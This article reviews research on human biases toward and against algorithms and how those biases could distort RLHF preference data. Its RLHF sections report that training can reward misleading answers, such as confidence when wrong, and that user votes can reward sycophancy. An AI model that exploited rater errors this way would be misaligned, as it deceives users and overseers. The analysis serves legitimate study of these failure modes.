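# How human biases toward and against algorithms distort the preference data used to train AI models

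## How people judge algorithms and how their judgements train models

The companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion. They show people, called raters, two or more answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones chosen. The records of these choices are called preference data. Psychologists were studying how people respond to machine advice long before chatbots existed. Their experiments show that people sometimes follow an algorithm they should doubt, and sometimes ignore one that is more accurate than they are. Raters are also responding to a machine, and if they make the same errors, preference data will contain them, and models may learn to give answers that look better than they are.

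Suppose a user pastes a long program into a chatbot and asks why it sometimes loses a record when two people save at the same moment. One answer confidently blames the database software and supplies a fix. Another begins with a hedge ("I'm not sure, but") and suggests that two parts of the program are overwriting the same file. The hedged answer is right, but the rater choosing between them did not write the program, cannot run it and has only a few minutes. The rater can see tone, length and layout more easily than correctness, and so could easily pick the confident answer. Picking the confident answer would be sensible if the model were well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

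### Too much trust and too little

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the phrase to mean choosing a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have since cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of machines. A workable definition of algorithm aversion that covers both uses is relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, or less than on a human who is no more accurate.

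Algorithm appreciation is the reverse pattern, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person. If an experiment compares a computer's recommendation with a doctor's, participants may prefer the doctor because they expect doctors to be right more often, and researchers can't tell whether that preference is prejudice or good sense. Logg and colleagues therefore gave everyone identical numbers and changed only the stated source.

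Automation bias, an older idea from studies of aviation and health care, means accepting an automated suggestion without checking it enough to catch its errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, adopts a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the machine, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In rating work, the natural measure is the detection rate, which is the share of errors in AI output that a rater notices.

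*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance, defines the first as accepting incorrect AI advice and the second as rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, and how much people rely on a system may not match how much they trust it. People may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*), and a paid rater on a deadline has both motives.

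How much people should trust a system's advice depends on how accurate it is. Rejecting half of its recommendations is prudent if the system is usually wrong, but wasteful if it is nearly always right. Even the right overall level of trust doesn't guarantee good decisions, because accuracy also depends on which recommendations people reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. In a yes-or-no task, their combined accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only the wrong recommendations, and 33% if the person overrides only correct ones.

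Counting over-reliance case by case can also mislead, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose a system is right nine times in ten, while a person is right six times in ten and cannot tell the system's good recommendations from its bad ones. The person's best policy is to follow the system every time. Every remaining mistake then comes from accepting incorrect advice, and so counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. Guo and colleagues instead look at the cases where person and system disagree, and compare how often the person sides with the system to how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They then separate the accuracy people lose by siding with the system too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by siding with it in the wrong cases. This distinction matters for rating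 because a rater who compares two answers from the same model cannot side with the model too often, and the whole task is to tell the good answer from the bad one.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on advice-taking comes from a single design, the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a second one. The experimenter works out how far the advice moved the participant:

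weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a participant moves from their first estimate toward the advice. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the figure 163 pounds. A participant who first guessed 143 and then revised the guess to 149 would have moved 6 of a possible 20 pounds, a weight of advice of 0.3.

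Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice a mean weight of 0.39. By the usual benchmark of 0.5, people rely too much on their own opinion, but that benchmark assumes two independent and equally good guesses, whose average tends to beat either one. Under a more general rule in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), someone who regards the advice as r times as precise as their first estimate gives it a weight of r/(1 + r), which is 0.5 when r is 1 and 0.8 when r is 4. The advice of 163 pounds was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment, and the correct answer was 164, so splitting the difference from 143 would have left the participant 11 pounds short. Someone could therefore give that advice a weight of 0.3 when it is labelled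 as human and 0.5 when it is labelled as an algorithm's, showing algorithm appreciation while still relying on the advice too little.

People seldom know how good an advisor is, so they go by what the experimenter tells them. Across the datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it was poor, and 48% when the description suggested it was good. It is less clear whether the advice's actual accuracy had a separate effect, because the team could code accuracy for only 35% of their results and left it out of their combined analysis.

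The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, and researchers usually record a participant who moves away from the advice as a zero. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.3 can come from a group in which everyone moves about a third of the way towards the advice, or from one in which seven in ten people keep their first estimate and three in ten adopt the advice outright. To see how individuals used advice, Love, Gronau and colleagues had 89 people repeatedly judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display with a machine as advisor (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024). The most common strategy was to average one's own estimate with the machine's. For yes-or-no questions, where the ratio is of little use, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) keeps the three stages but records a prediction and a confidence rating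 before and after the AI's advice.

### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to change a model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model. Engineers first need a language model that can already follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

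The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and raters choose the one they prefer. In the example of the faulty program, if a rater wrongly prefers the confident answer, the record contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but no sign that the choice was a mistake.

Engineers then fit the reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It stands in for the raters, who cannot read everything that the language model will write during training. To get from choices to scores, engineers normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In symbols, following Lambert, in *Lecture 8*,

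P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether a response is true, or for how hard the rater found it to check.

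In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. Developers often repeat the whole cycle. Training rewards predicted approval throughout, so Casper and colleagues warn that it will favour misleading answers that raters mistakenly approve of. Their examples include models that get better feedback for sounding confident when they are wrong.

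RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the training signal comes from an automatic check, such as a test that code must pass. Where such a check exists, a rater's bias toward confident prose matters less. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems. The troublesome cases are those where a right answer exists but neither a program nor the rater can check it.

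### Four forms of feedback

Raters give feedback in several forms, and a bias can distort one form without affecting another. Most training uses pairwise comparison, in which the rater marks a preference between two responses. The scale may have five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points that force a choice, but engineers usually reduce the mark to a win or loss. A preference for confident wording can do a great deal of harm here because it favors the response that sounds more confident, while a general suspicion of machines should do little because it affects both responses equally.

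General suspicion of AI can distort absolute scores, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for a single response, more than direct comparisons between responses. A rater who takes a point off every AI answer turns a 5 and a 3 into a 4 and a 2. The order stays the same, so any comparison that engineers build from this rater's scores alone is unaffected. But if they mix those scores with a more trusting rater's, one response can rank below another only because the suspicious rater scored it.

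Chatbot users can often press a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which gives one bit of information about one response. They choose when to vote, and they are judging answers to their own questions, on which they may have firm views. Their votes can therefore reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when doing so makes the answer less accurate. Paid raters who write their own prompts are in a similar position. In *Preference Data*, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, a question he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman.

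In correction, a person edits a model's output, such as an answer or an outline on a medical scan. This is where automation bias can most clearly enter the data, because any error the person overlooks is recorded as an approved answer. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* raises this possibility for people who label images with an algorithm's help. Comparing two responses would not carry the same risk unless the rater could also see an AI's verdict.

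### Where preference data comes from

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data behind the most popular models. A developer contracts with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions for the raters, and receives their judgements in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. The developer can expect to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still working out what they want. Developers prefer judgements of their own model's recent output to judgements of another model's. They also collect choices from the public, for example by showing a ChatGPT user two answers side by side. Some companies train on these choices, while others only use them to compare models. AI models now supply some of the preference data too, but outsiders do not know how much.

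Outsiders can inspect very little of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. The largest recent public sets are the HelpSteer collections from the chip company NVIDIA. Contracts with vendors often forbid releasing the data. In 2022, OpenAI published the instructions for the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It later took them down, though Lambert recovered a copy. So outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its raters received, and a bias found in a public dataset may be weaker or stronger in private ones.

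### What has to be true for the bias to reach a model

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists systematic human error in training signals as a research problem. The problem concerns cases where the model has more expertise in the task than its raters, and where the quality of its outputs is knowable in theory even if the raters cannot see it. Raters may err because of limited attention, prior beliefs, cognitive biases or flawed reasoning. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a bias that most raters share does not. The agenda's example is code that human judges cannot assess by reading alone, as with the rater and the faulty program. UK AISI also asks whether raters who get help from another AI system tend to ignore its advice or defer to it too much, given how accurate it is.

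The errors seen in advice experiments can distort a trained model only if three conditions hold. First, people's misjudgements of algorithmic advice must depend on something other than its accuracy, such as a label, a visible mistake or a confident tone. Second, raters must make the same errors, although they work under different conditions from people in the laboratory. Raters follow written instructions, are often paid per item, and in an ordinary comparison don't record a first estimate from which a shift could be measured. Third, the errors must carry through training into the model's behaviour, rather than getting lost among the disagreements of many raters or in the batches that developers discard.

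## Experiments on who gave the advice and how it was described

Source labels are among the easiest to study of the cues that could mislead a rater, because an experimenter can change the label without changing the advice. Researchers have compared people's responses to human and machine advisers for more than twenty years, and some results show a bias toward algorithms while others show a bias against them. Much of this conflict comes from the researchers' choice of which human to compare with the algorithm.

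### Identical advice under two labels

In their first experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 202 people an estimate of 163 pounds for the person in the photograph. Half of them read that this was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.30 when it was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm. Before and after receiving the advice, they also rated the chance that their own estimate was within ten pounds of the truth. That rating rose by about 9 points out of 100 in the algorithm group and by about half as much in the other group.

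The team then asked 215 people to predict where ten songwould stand in the next *Billboard* chart. Participants gave the same advice a weight of 0.37 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.21 when it was attributed to other people. Another 286 people read a description of a man or a woman, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the first person would find the second. Here the weights were 0.38 and 0.26, respectively. In both tasks, participants predicted other people's tastes rather than reporting their own, so the results may not apply to a rater who is asked which poem is better.

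Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited largely through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict the results, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. The researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it about 0.11 less. Senior researchers' predictions were no better than graduate students'.

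Each participant in these experiments saw only one adviser, and people might feel differently when they choose between two. A further experiment with 154 people tested this with the photograph. Those who saw a single adviser again favoured the algorithm, by 0.50 to 0.35. Of the 52 who chose between an algorithm and another participant, 39 chose the algorithm.

The preference weakened when people had to give up their own judgement. Before estimating a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the choice was between the model and themselves. Participants also had more confidence in their own estimates than in another participant's, so part of what looks like distrust of machines in other studies may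 be confidence in oneself. A rater who has worked out an answer before reading the model's is also choosing between the model and their own judgement.

Expertise had a larger effect. Logg and colleagues asked 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals to make one estimate from the photograph and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the online workers were more accurate than the professionals with the algorithm's advice. The groups also differed in other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, and they were older on average), so the comparison can't show that expertise alone was responsible.

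In a last experiment, with 671 people, participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, but the increase was much smaller than the difference in quality justified. They read that their advice came either from one person chosen at random out of 314 or from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. They gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. One stranger's estimate deserves about as much weight as the participant's own, so they fell short by 0.26. The average of 314 people's estimates deserves nearly full weight, so they fell short by 0.66.

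### How expert each adviser sounds

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, tried to produce both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion in the same experiment. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them questions with answers from 0 to 100, such as how much purple was in a mixed colour, or how many people in 100 would find one painting more creative than another. The advice was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so it held no information about the right answer. Any difference in its influence had to come from how it was described.

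In the first experiment, the advisers were an AI called "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System" and another Mechanical Turk worker. Participants read that each had scored higher than most people in an earlier experiment, and they gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second, the advisers were a group of experts with years of experience and an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. This time participants gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45.

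For the third experiment, Hou and Jung used six descriptions and gave each participant one human and one machine. On average, humans and machines had about the same influence (0.52 and 0.56), but the individual descriptions were far apart:

| What participants read about the adviser | Mean weight of advice |
|---|---|
| A group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 |
| An AI that had outscored most participants | 0.61 |
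| A computer picked at random | 0.56 |
| An algorithm combining several workers' answers | 0.51 |
| A person picked at random | 0.44 |
| A Mechanical Turk worker who had outscored most participants | 0.41 |

A researcher would have reported algorithm appreciation after comparing only the AI with the Mechanical Turk worker, aversion after comparing only the algorithm with the experts, and no clear result after comparing only the random computer with the random person. Using the same words for both advisers does not solve the problem. Participants read that the AI and the worker had done equally well, but their names already suggested different levels of skill. The human descriptions also varied more than the machine descriptions.

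The earlier studies that Hou and Jung list show the same pattern. The human was usually a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person" in studies where people preferred the human, and another participant in studies where they preferred the algorithm. One series of studies on moral decisions found aversion to algorithms in nearly every case, but the result reversed when participants read that the doctor succeeded 75% of the time and the computer 95%.

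Hou and Jung also asked participants how knowledgeable each adviser seemed. After they accounted for these ratings, the difference between human and machine disappeared in the first two experiments, which suggests that people were responding to how competent the adviser seemed rather than to whether it was a machine. But participants gave the ratings after using the advice, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The samples were also small. Under rules fixed in advance, Hou and Jung kept 47 of 120 people in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. Many of the others failed an attention check or appeared to be dragging the answer slider at random.

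### Subjective questions and difficult ones

Another explanation for the mixed results is that people trust algorithms with some kinds of work and not others. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increased trust in the algorithm. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann explain in *Let the Machine Decide* that people think machines share humans' capacity for logic but lack emotion and intuition, and so expect machines to do worse at tasks where humans would rely on emotion or intuition.

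The evidence that the type of task matters is weaker than the evidence that apparent expertise does. Logg and colleagues found that people favored algorithmic advice even in matchmaking. Hou and Jung used both analytical and creative questions and found no reliable difference between them. They suggest that the type of task matters only when the two advisers seem about equally competent. The human adviser was typically well qualified in Castelo's experiments, but was a stranger or a crowd of strangers in Logg's. Such large gaps in apparent competence between the human and the algorithm could hide any effect of the task.

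Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, studied the effect of task difficulty. Their three experiments, with a total of 1,500 people, also independently tested algorithm appreciation. Participants counted the people in photographs of crowds, then saw advice attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the advice was always the correct count, and each participant saw only one source. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11, and by a further 0.04 when the picture was hard. In the second experiment, every participant saw both sources. The average difference in weight between the sources fell to 0.07 and came entirely from the hard pictures.

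In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true count. Participants noticed, at least to some extent, under both labels. They gave the bad advice 0.11 less weight than the good advice when it was attributed to the crowd, and 0.14 less when it was attributed to the algorithm.

Studies disagree about the effect of difficulty. In Logg's photograph experiment, people who found the task harder did not rely more on either source, and Bogert and colleagues mention another study in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. However, Bogert and colleagues controlled difficulty directly, whereas Logg and colleagues only asked participants how hard the task had felt. If Bogert and colleagues' result holds for rating, labels will matter most for the answers that raters are least able to check.

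### The same text under a different author

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had people compare two pieces of writing, which is much closer to a rater's work than guessing a number. They used thirty retellings from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells a trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They paired each retelling, in English translation, with a version that GPT-4 wrote in the same style, and asked 556 people which text in each pair fitted the style better. One group saw no information about the authors, another saw the correct authors, and a third saw the authors swapped.

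People chose GPT-4's text 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau. Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points. Labels also seem to have sped up decisions, which took about 116 seconds without them and about 90 seconds with them.

Some of this may have been respect for a famous writer, since the human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against "a human", and the bias stayed about the same size. But they ran these checks only on language models, so nobody knows how much of the 13.7 points would remain if people saw these other labels.

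Thirteen language models did the same judging task as the human participants and showed a much larger bias. They chose GPT-4's text 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a gap of 34.3 points between correct and swapped labels. All thirteen favoured the text labelled as human. In a second study, fourteen models judged texts written by all fourteen, and the gap was 25.8 points.

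One test of whether judges read the texts or just followed the labels used a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter. GPT-4's text was supposed to avoid the letter *e* but broke this rule nine times. AI judges chose it in 29% of cases when it was correctly labeled and in 64% when it was labeled as Queneau's. For people, the share fell from 39% to 18%. Only about thirty people saw each version, so the fall may be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them more forgiving, and they seem to have checked the text against the rule.

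The models also wrote short reasons for their choices. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of these reasons, each pair written by one model judging the same two texts with correct labels and with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in about a third of the pairs. Arguments about whether a text obeyed the rules of its style favored one text under correct labels and the other under swapped labels in 30% of the pairs where they appeared, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. A model writes its reasons after choosing, so they may not describe how it chose, but they show that an AI judge can plausibly justify either verdict.

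This matters for preference data because AI models now supply some of it. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the prejudice in training, partly from the human preferences used to align them. If so, a human bias about algorithms has passed to the models and, unexpectedly, led them to undervalue AI writing. But the experiments tested finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

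AI judges favour humans in some tasks and algorithms in others. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), researchers showed language models evidence of how well a human expert and an algorithm had performed, then asked them to bet on one. The models favoured the algorithm more than its record justified in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, and favoured the human in only three. An earlier experiment in the same paper gave a contrasting result. Developers who use AI judges therefore can't correct for their bias by assuming that it always runs in one direction.

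### What the pooled results show

Two large meta-analyses combine these experiments with many others. To add up studies that used different scales, they convert each result into Cohen's d:

d = (mean response to the AI − mean response to the human) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. In Logg's first experiment, dividing the difference of 0.15 by the standard deviation of about 0.36 gives a d of 0.42. A positive d means people favoured the AI, and a negative d means they favoured the human.

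Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, a small preference for humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a person judging the human would respond more favourably than a person judging the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Results vary widely between studies. In the team's published analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, a new result should usually fall between −1.20 and 0.78, a range that extends from strong aversion to strong appreciation.

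The same analysis supports Hou and Jung's explanation. The average d was −0.27 when researchers compared the AI with a human expert and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. Since 355 of the 440 effects involved an expert, much of the overall preference for humans comes from the researchers' choice of comparison. Some of that preference is also reasonable, since the average d was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human. When the two performed equally well, d was still −0.23, which is closer to true algorithm aversion.

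Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors argue instead that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for it to take account of anyone's personal circumstances. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks that meet both conditions, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where people want a human who can recognise what is particular about them. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the team sorted 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, by whether both conditions held. The average d was 0.27 when they did and −0.50 in all other cases.

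The two conditions predict the average result better than the result of any one experiment. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, with eight extreme results excluded, four in five new studies of capable, impersonal AI should give a d between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find aversion. Sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they were worked less well, which also suggests that a task's subjectivity is not the main cause. The pooled studies include the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo, and Hou and Jung, so the analysis partly summarizes that evidence and doesn't confirm it independently.

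Study design also affected the results. Participants see only one source in a between-subjects design and both in a within-subjects design. *Descriptive Statistics* reports an average d of −0.19 for between-subjects designs and −0.38 for within-subjects designs, and Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation in between-subjects designs. Seeing both sources probably draws attention to the difference between them. It does not always produce aversion, though, since most people whom Logg and colleagues asked to choose between two advisers still chose the algorithm.

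The meta-analyses are less consistent on whether attitudes and behaviour differ. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI were most negative in people's feelings (−0.31), less so in their behaviour (−0.22) and least in their thoughts (−0.11), such as judgements of its competence. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour, but they counted both feelings and thoughts as attitudes, so the two findings are hard to compare. Zehnle's team also found that people respond most negatively to robots, whereas Qin's found that people appreciate robots more than algorithms without a body. These robot findings don't apply directly to chatbots, which have no body, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on any single moderator in either analysis.

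Attitudes have also shifted over time. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average d was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. For thoughts about AI in the later period, it was 0.02, which is effectively no preference. Researchers may have been studying different questions by then, so the public did not necessarily become more trusting. Neither analysis has much evidence on modern chatbots, because Zehnle's studies end in 2023 and Qin's in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

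### Language models as advisers

Most of the older experiments gave participants a single number from an adviser they could not talk to. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to a language model, talked to another person, or received no advice before making an incentivized decision. They preferred the model's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did. Their average confidence in the decision was 82.7 out of 100 after talking to the model, 83.4 after talking to a person and 78.7 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The model and the human advisers wrote their own advice, so participants may have preferred the model because of what it wrote rather than because it was an AI.

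The gap between liking advice and acting on it matters for training because raters almost never have to act on the answers they prefer. If people can prefer an adviser that has no effect on their decisions, weight of advice may miss some of the preferences that end up in training data. It may also pick up effects that don't appear in ratings.

In a preregistered online experiment, Antoniou (2025), *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to judge answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This is some evidence that the label has less effect when people can judge a complete answer. However, Haverals and Martin's participants also had complete texts, and the label still affected their judgments, perhaps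 because the task was literary and people think human authorship matters more there.

### When every answer comes from an AI

Unlike nearly all of these participants, raters know that an AI wrote both answers. A general liking or distrust of machines therefore cancels out in an ordinary comparison, as does most of the effect that Logg and colleagues measured. Developers can thus learn less about their data from the long dispute over whether people like or dislike algorithms than the number of studies suggests.

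The label can still distort a comparison if it affects the two answers unequally. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that when an AI recommended investing, its advice had no significant effect on expert investors' evaluations, because they believed that such a recommendation required tacit knowledge that an AI could not use well. They were more willing to accept its advice against investing, and advice from humans did not produce this asymmetry. Something similar could happen with chatbots. Suppose a user writes that a friend has stopped replying to messages, and the model produces one answer that responds to the user's feelings and another that lists practical steps. A rater who shares the common belief that machines lack emotion may find the first answer hollow and choose the second, but might have chosen the first if a person had written it. This example is a guess, since none of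 these experiments tested raters in this way.

Labels also regain their full effect whenever the two answers have different sources. If a developer mixes human-written answers with a model's and lets raters see which is which, it repeats the comparison that Haverals and Martin ran. The simplest remedy is to hide who wrote each answer. Naming two different AI models is likely to matter less. In Hou and Jung's third experiment, results for the three machine descriptions ranged only from 0.51 to 0.61, and no two differed reliably. But none of those machines was a well-known product, and a rater who believes that one company's model is the best may well judge its answers more leniently.

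When raters score or correct a single answer, knowing that an AI wrote it can affect their judgment even without a human alternative. A rater who gets help from a second AI system is in the same position as Logg's participants, who had their own opinion and an algorithm's advice. If Bogert and colleagues are right about the effect of difficulty, the rater will rely on that advice most when the answer is hardest to check.

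## Experiments on mistakes that people notice and mistakes they miss

Unlike most participants in the labelling experiments, many participants in the 2015 experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name found out whether the advice was right. After Dietvorst and colleagues let them watch a statistical model make forecasts, these participants became less willing to rely on it, although it was more accurate than they were. In research on automation bias, people have done nearly the opposite and accepted wrong answers that they could have checked.

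### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first of the five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read a few facts about each of a series of real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. They then predicted the student's percentile in the class on a combined measure of grades, classmates' respect and career success. They all knew that a statistical model also predicted each student's percentile from the same facts.

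The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far each was from the truth. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results. A third made forecasts and saw both their own errors and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Then, before making ten forecasts for money, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

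Dietvorst and colleagues repeated this design online with 1,036 people, who predicted where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Two later reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, matched the published statistics and give the choices in each group:

| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model (students, 361 people) | Chose the model (airline passengers, 1,036 people) |
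|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Most people who had not seen the model at work chose it, so the finding reflects experience with an imperfect algorithm rather than a general dislike of algorithms. Choosing their own forecasts also cost people money. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own. In the task about airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model perform still reduced the share who chose it.

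The other three studies tested whether the result depended on details of the design. A study of 410 people, the first to use the airline task, found a similar result. In another study, 354 people chose between the model and a participant from the first study, and once again, seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it. As in Logg's experiments, people were more willing to choose the model over another participant than over themselves.

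In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts but were paid under different rules. People who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result chose the model less often than people under stricter rules. They were more confident in their own forecasts, presumably because the looser rule was easier to meet, but no less confident in the model's.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who were shown both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. In the four studies with a comparison group, people who saw both sets of forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen the model's. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the difference remained clear in three of the four studies, but in the study of 410 people it could have been due to chance.

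### Why people gave up on the model

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the first study, people rated their confidence in the model's forecasts and their own on a scale from 1 to 5. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 3.2 among people who had seen only their own forecasts, but 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts and 2.6 among those who had seen both. Average confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 in all four groups. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it. Only one of these studies found a clear drop in confidence in the human after people saw the human perform.

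Lower confidence in the model explains only part of why people chose the human. People who had seen the model were about equally confident in it and in the human, yet most of those with equal confidence chose the human. People seem to want the algorithm to be clearly better before they give up their own judgement.

One objection is that people initially expected too much of the model. In the first study, the control group guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The true figure was about 18%, judging by the bonuses. People who had seen the model guessed 28%, or 37% if they had also seen their own forecasts, so experience made their beliefs more accurate. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that such inflated expectations may explain why people rely less on algorithms after seeing them err. Prahl and Van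 Swol also found this drop in reliance in 2017.

Inflated expectations can explain why people lost confidence in the model, but not why so few bet on it. People who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed, on average, that the model would hit the target 37% of the time and that they themselves would hit it 32% of the time, yet only 23% of them bet on the model.

Beliefs about learning may also matter. Participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have treated the model's mistakes as permanent. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed that people accept the greater variability of human forecasts for a chance of being almost exactly right, as Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes. The 2015 data give this explanation little support, since participants thought the model was more likely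 than the human to make a perfect forecast.

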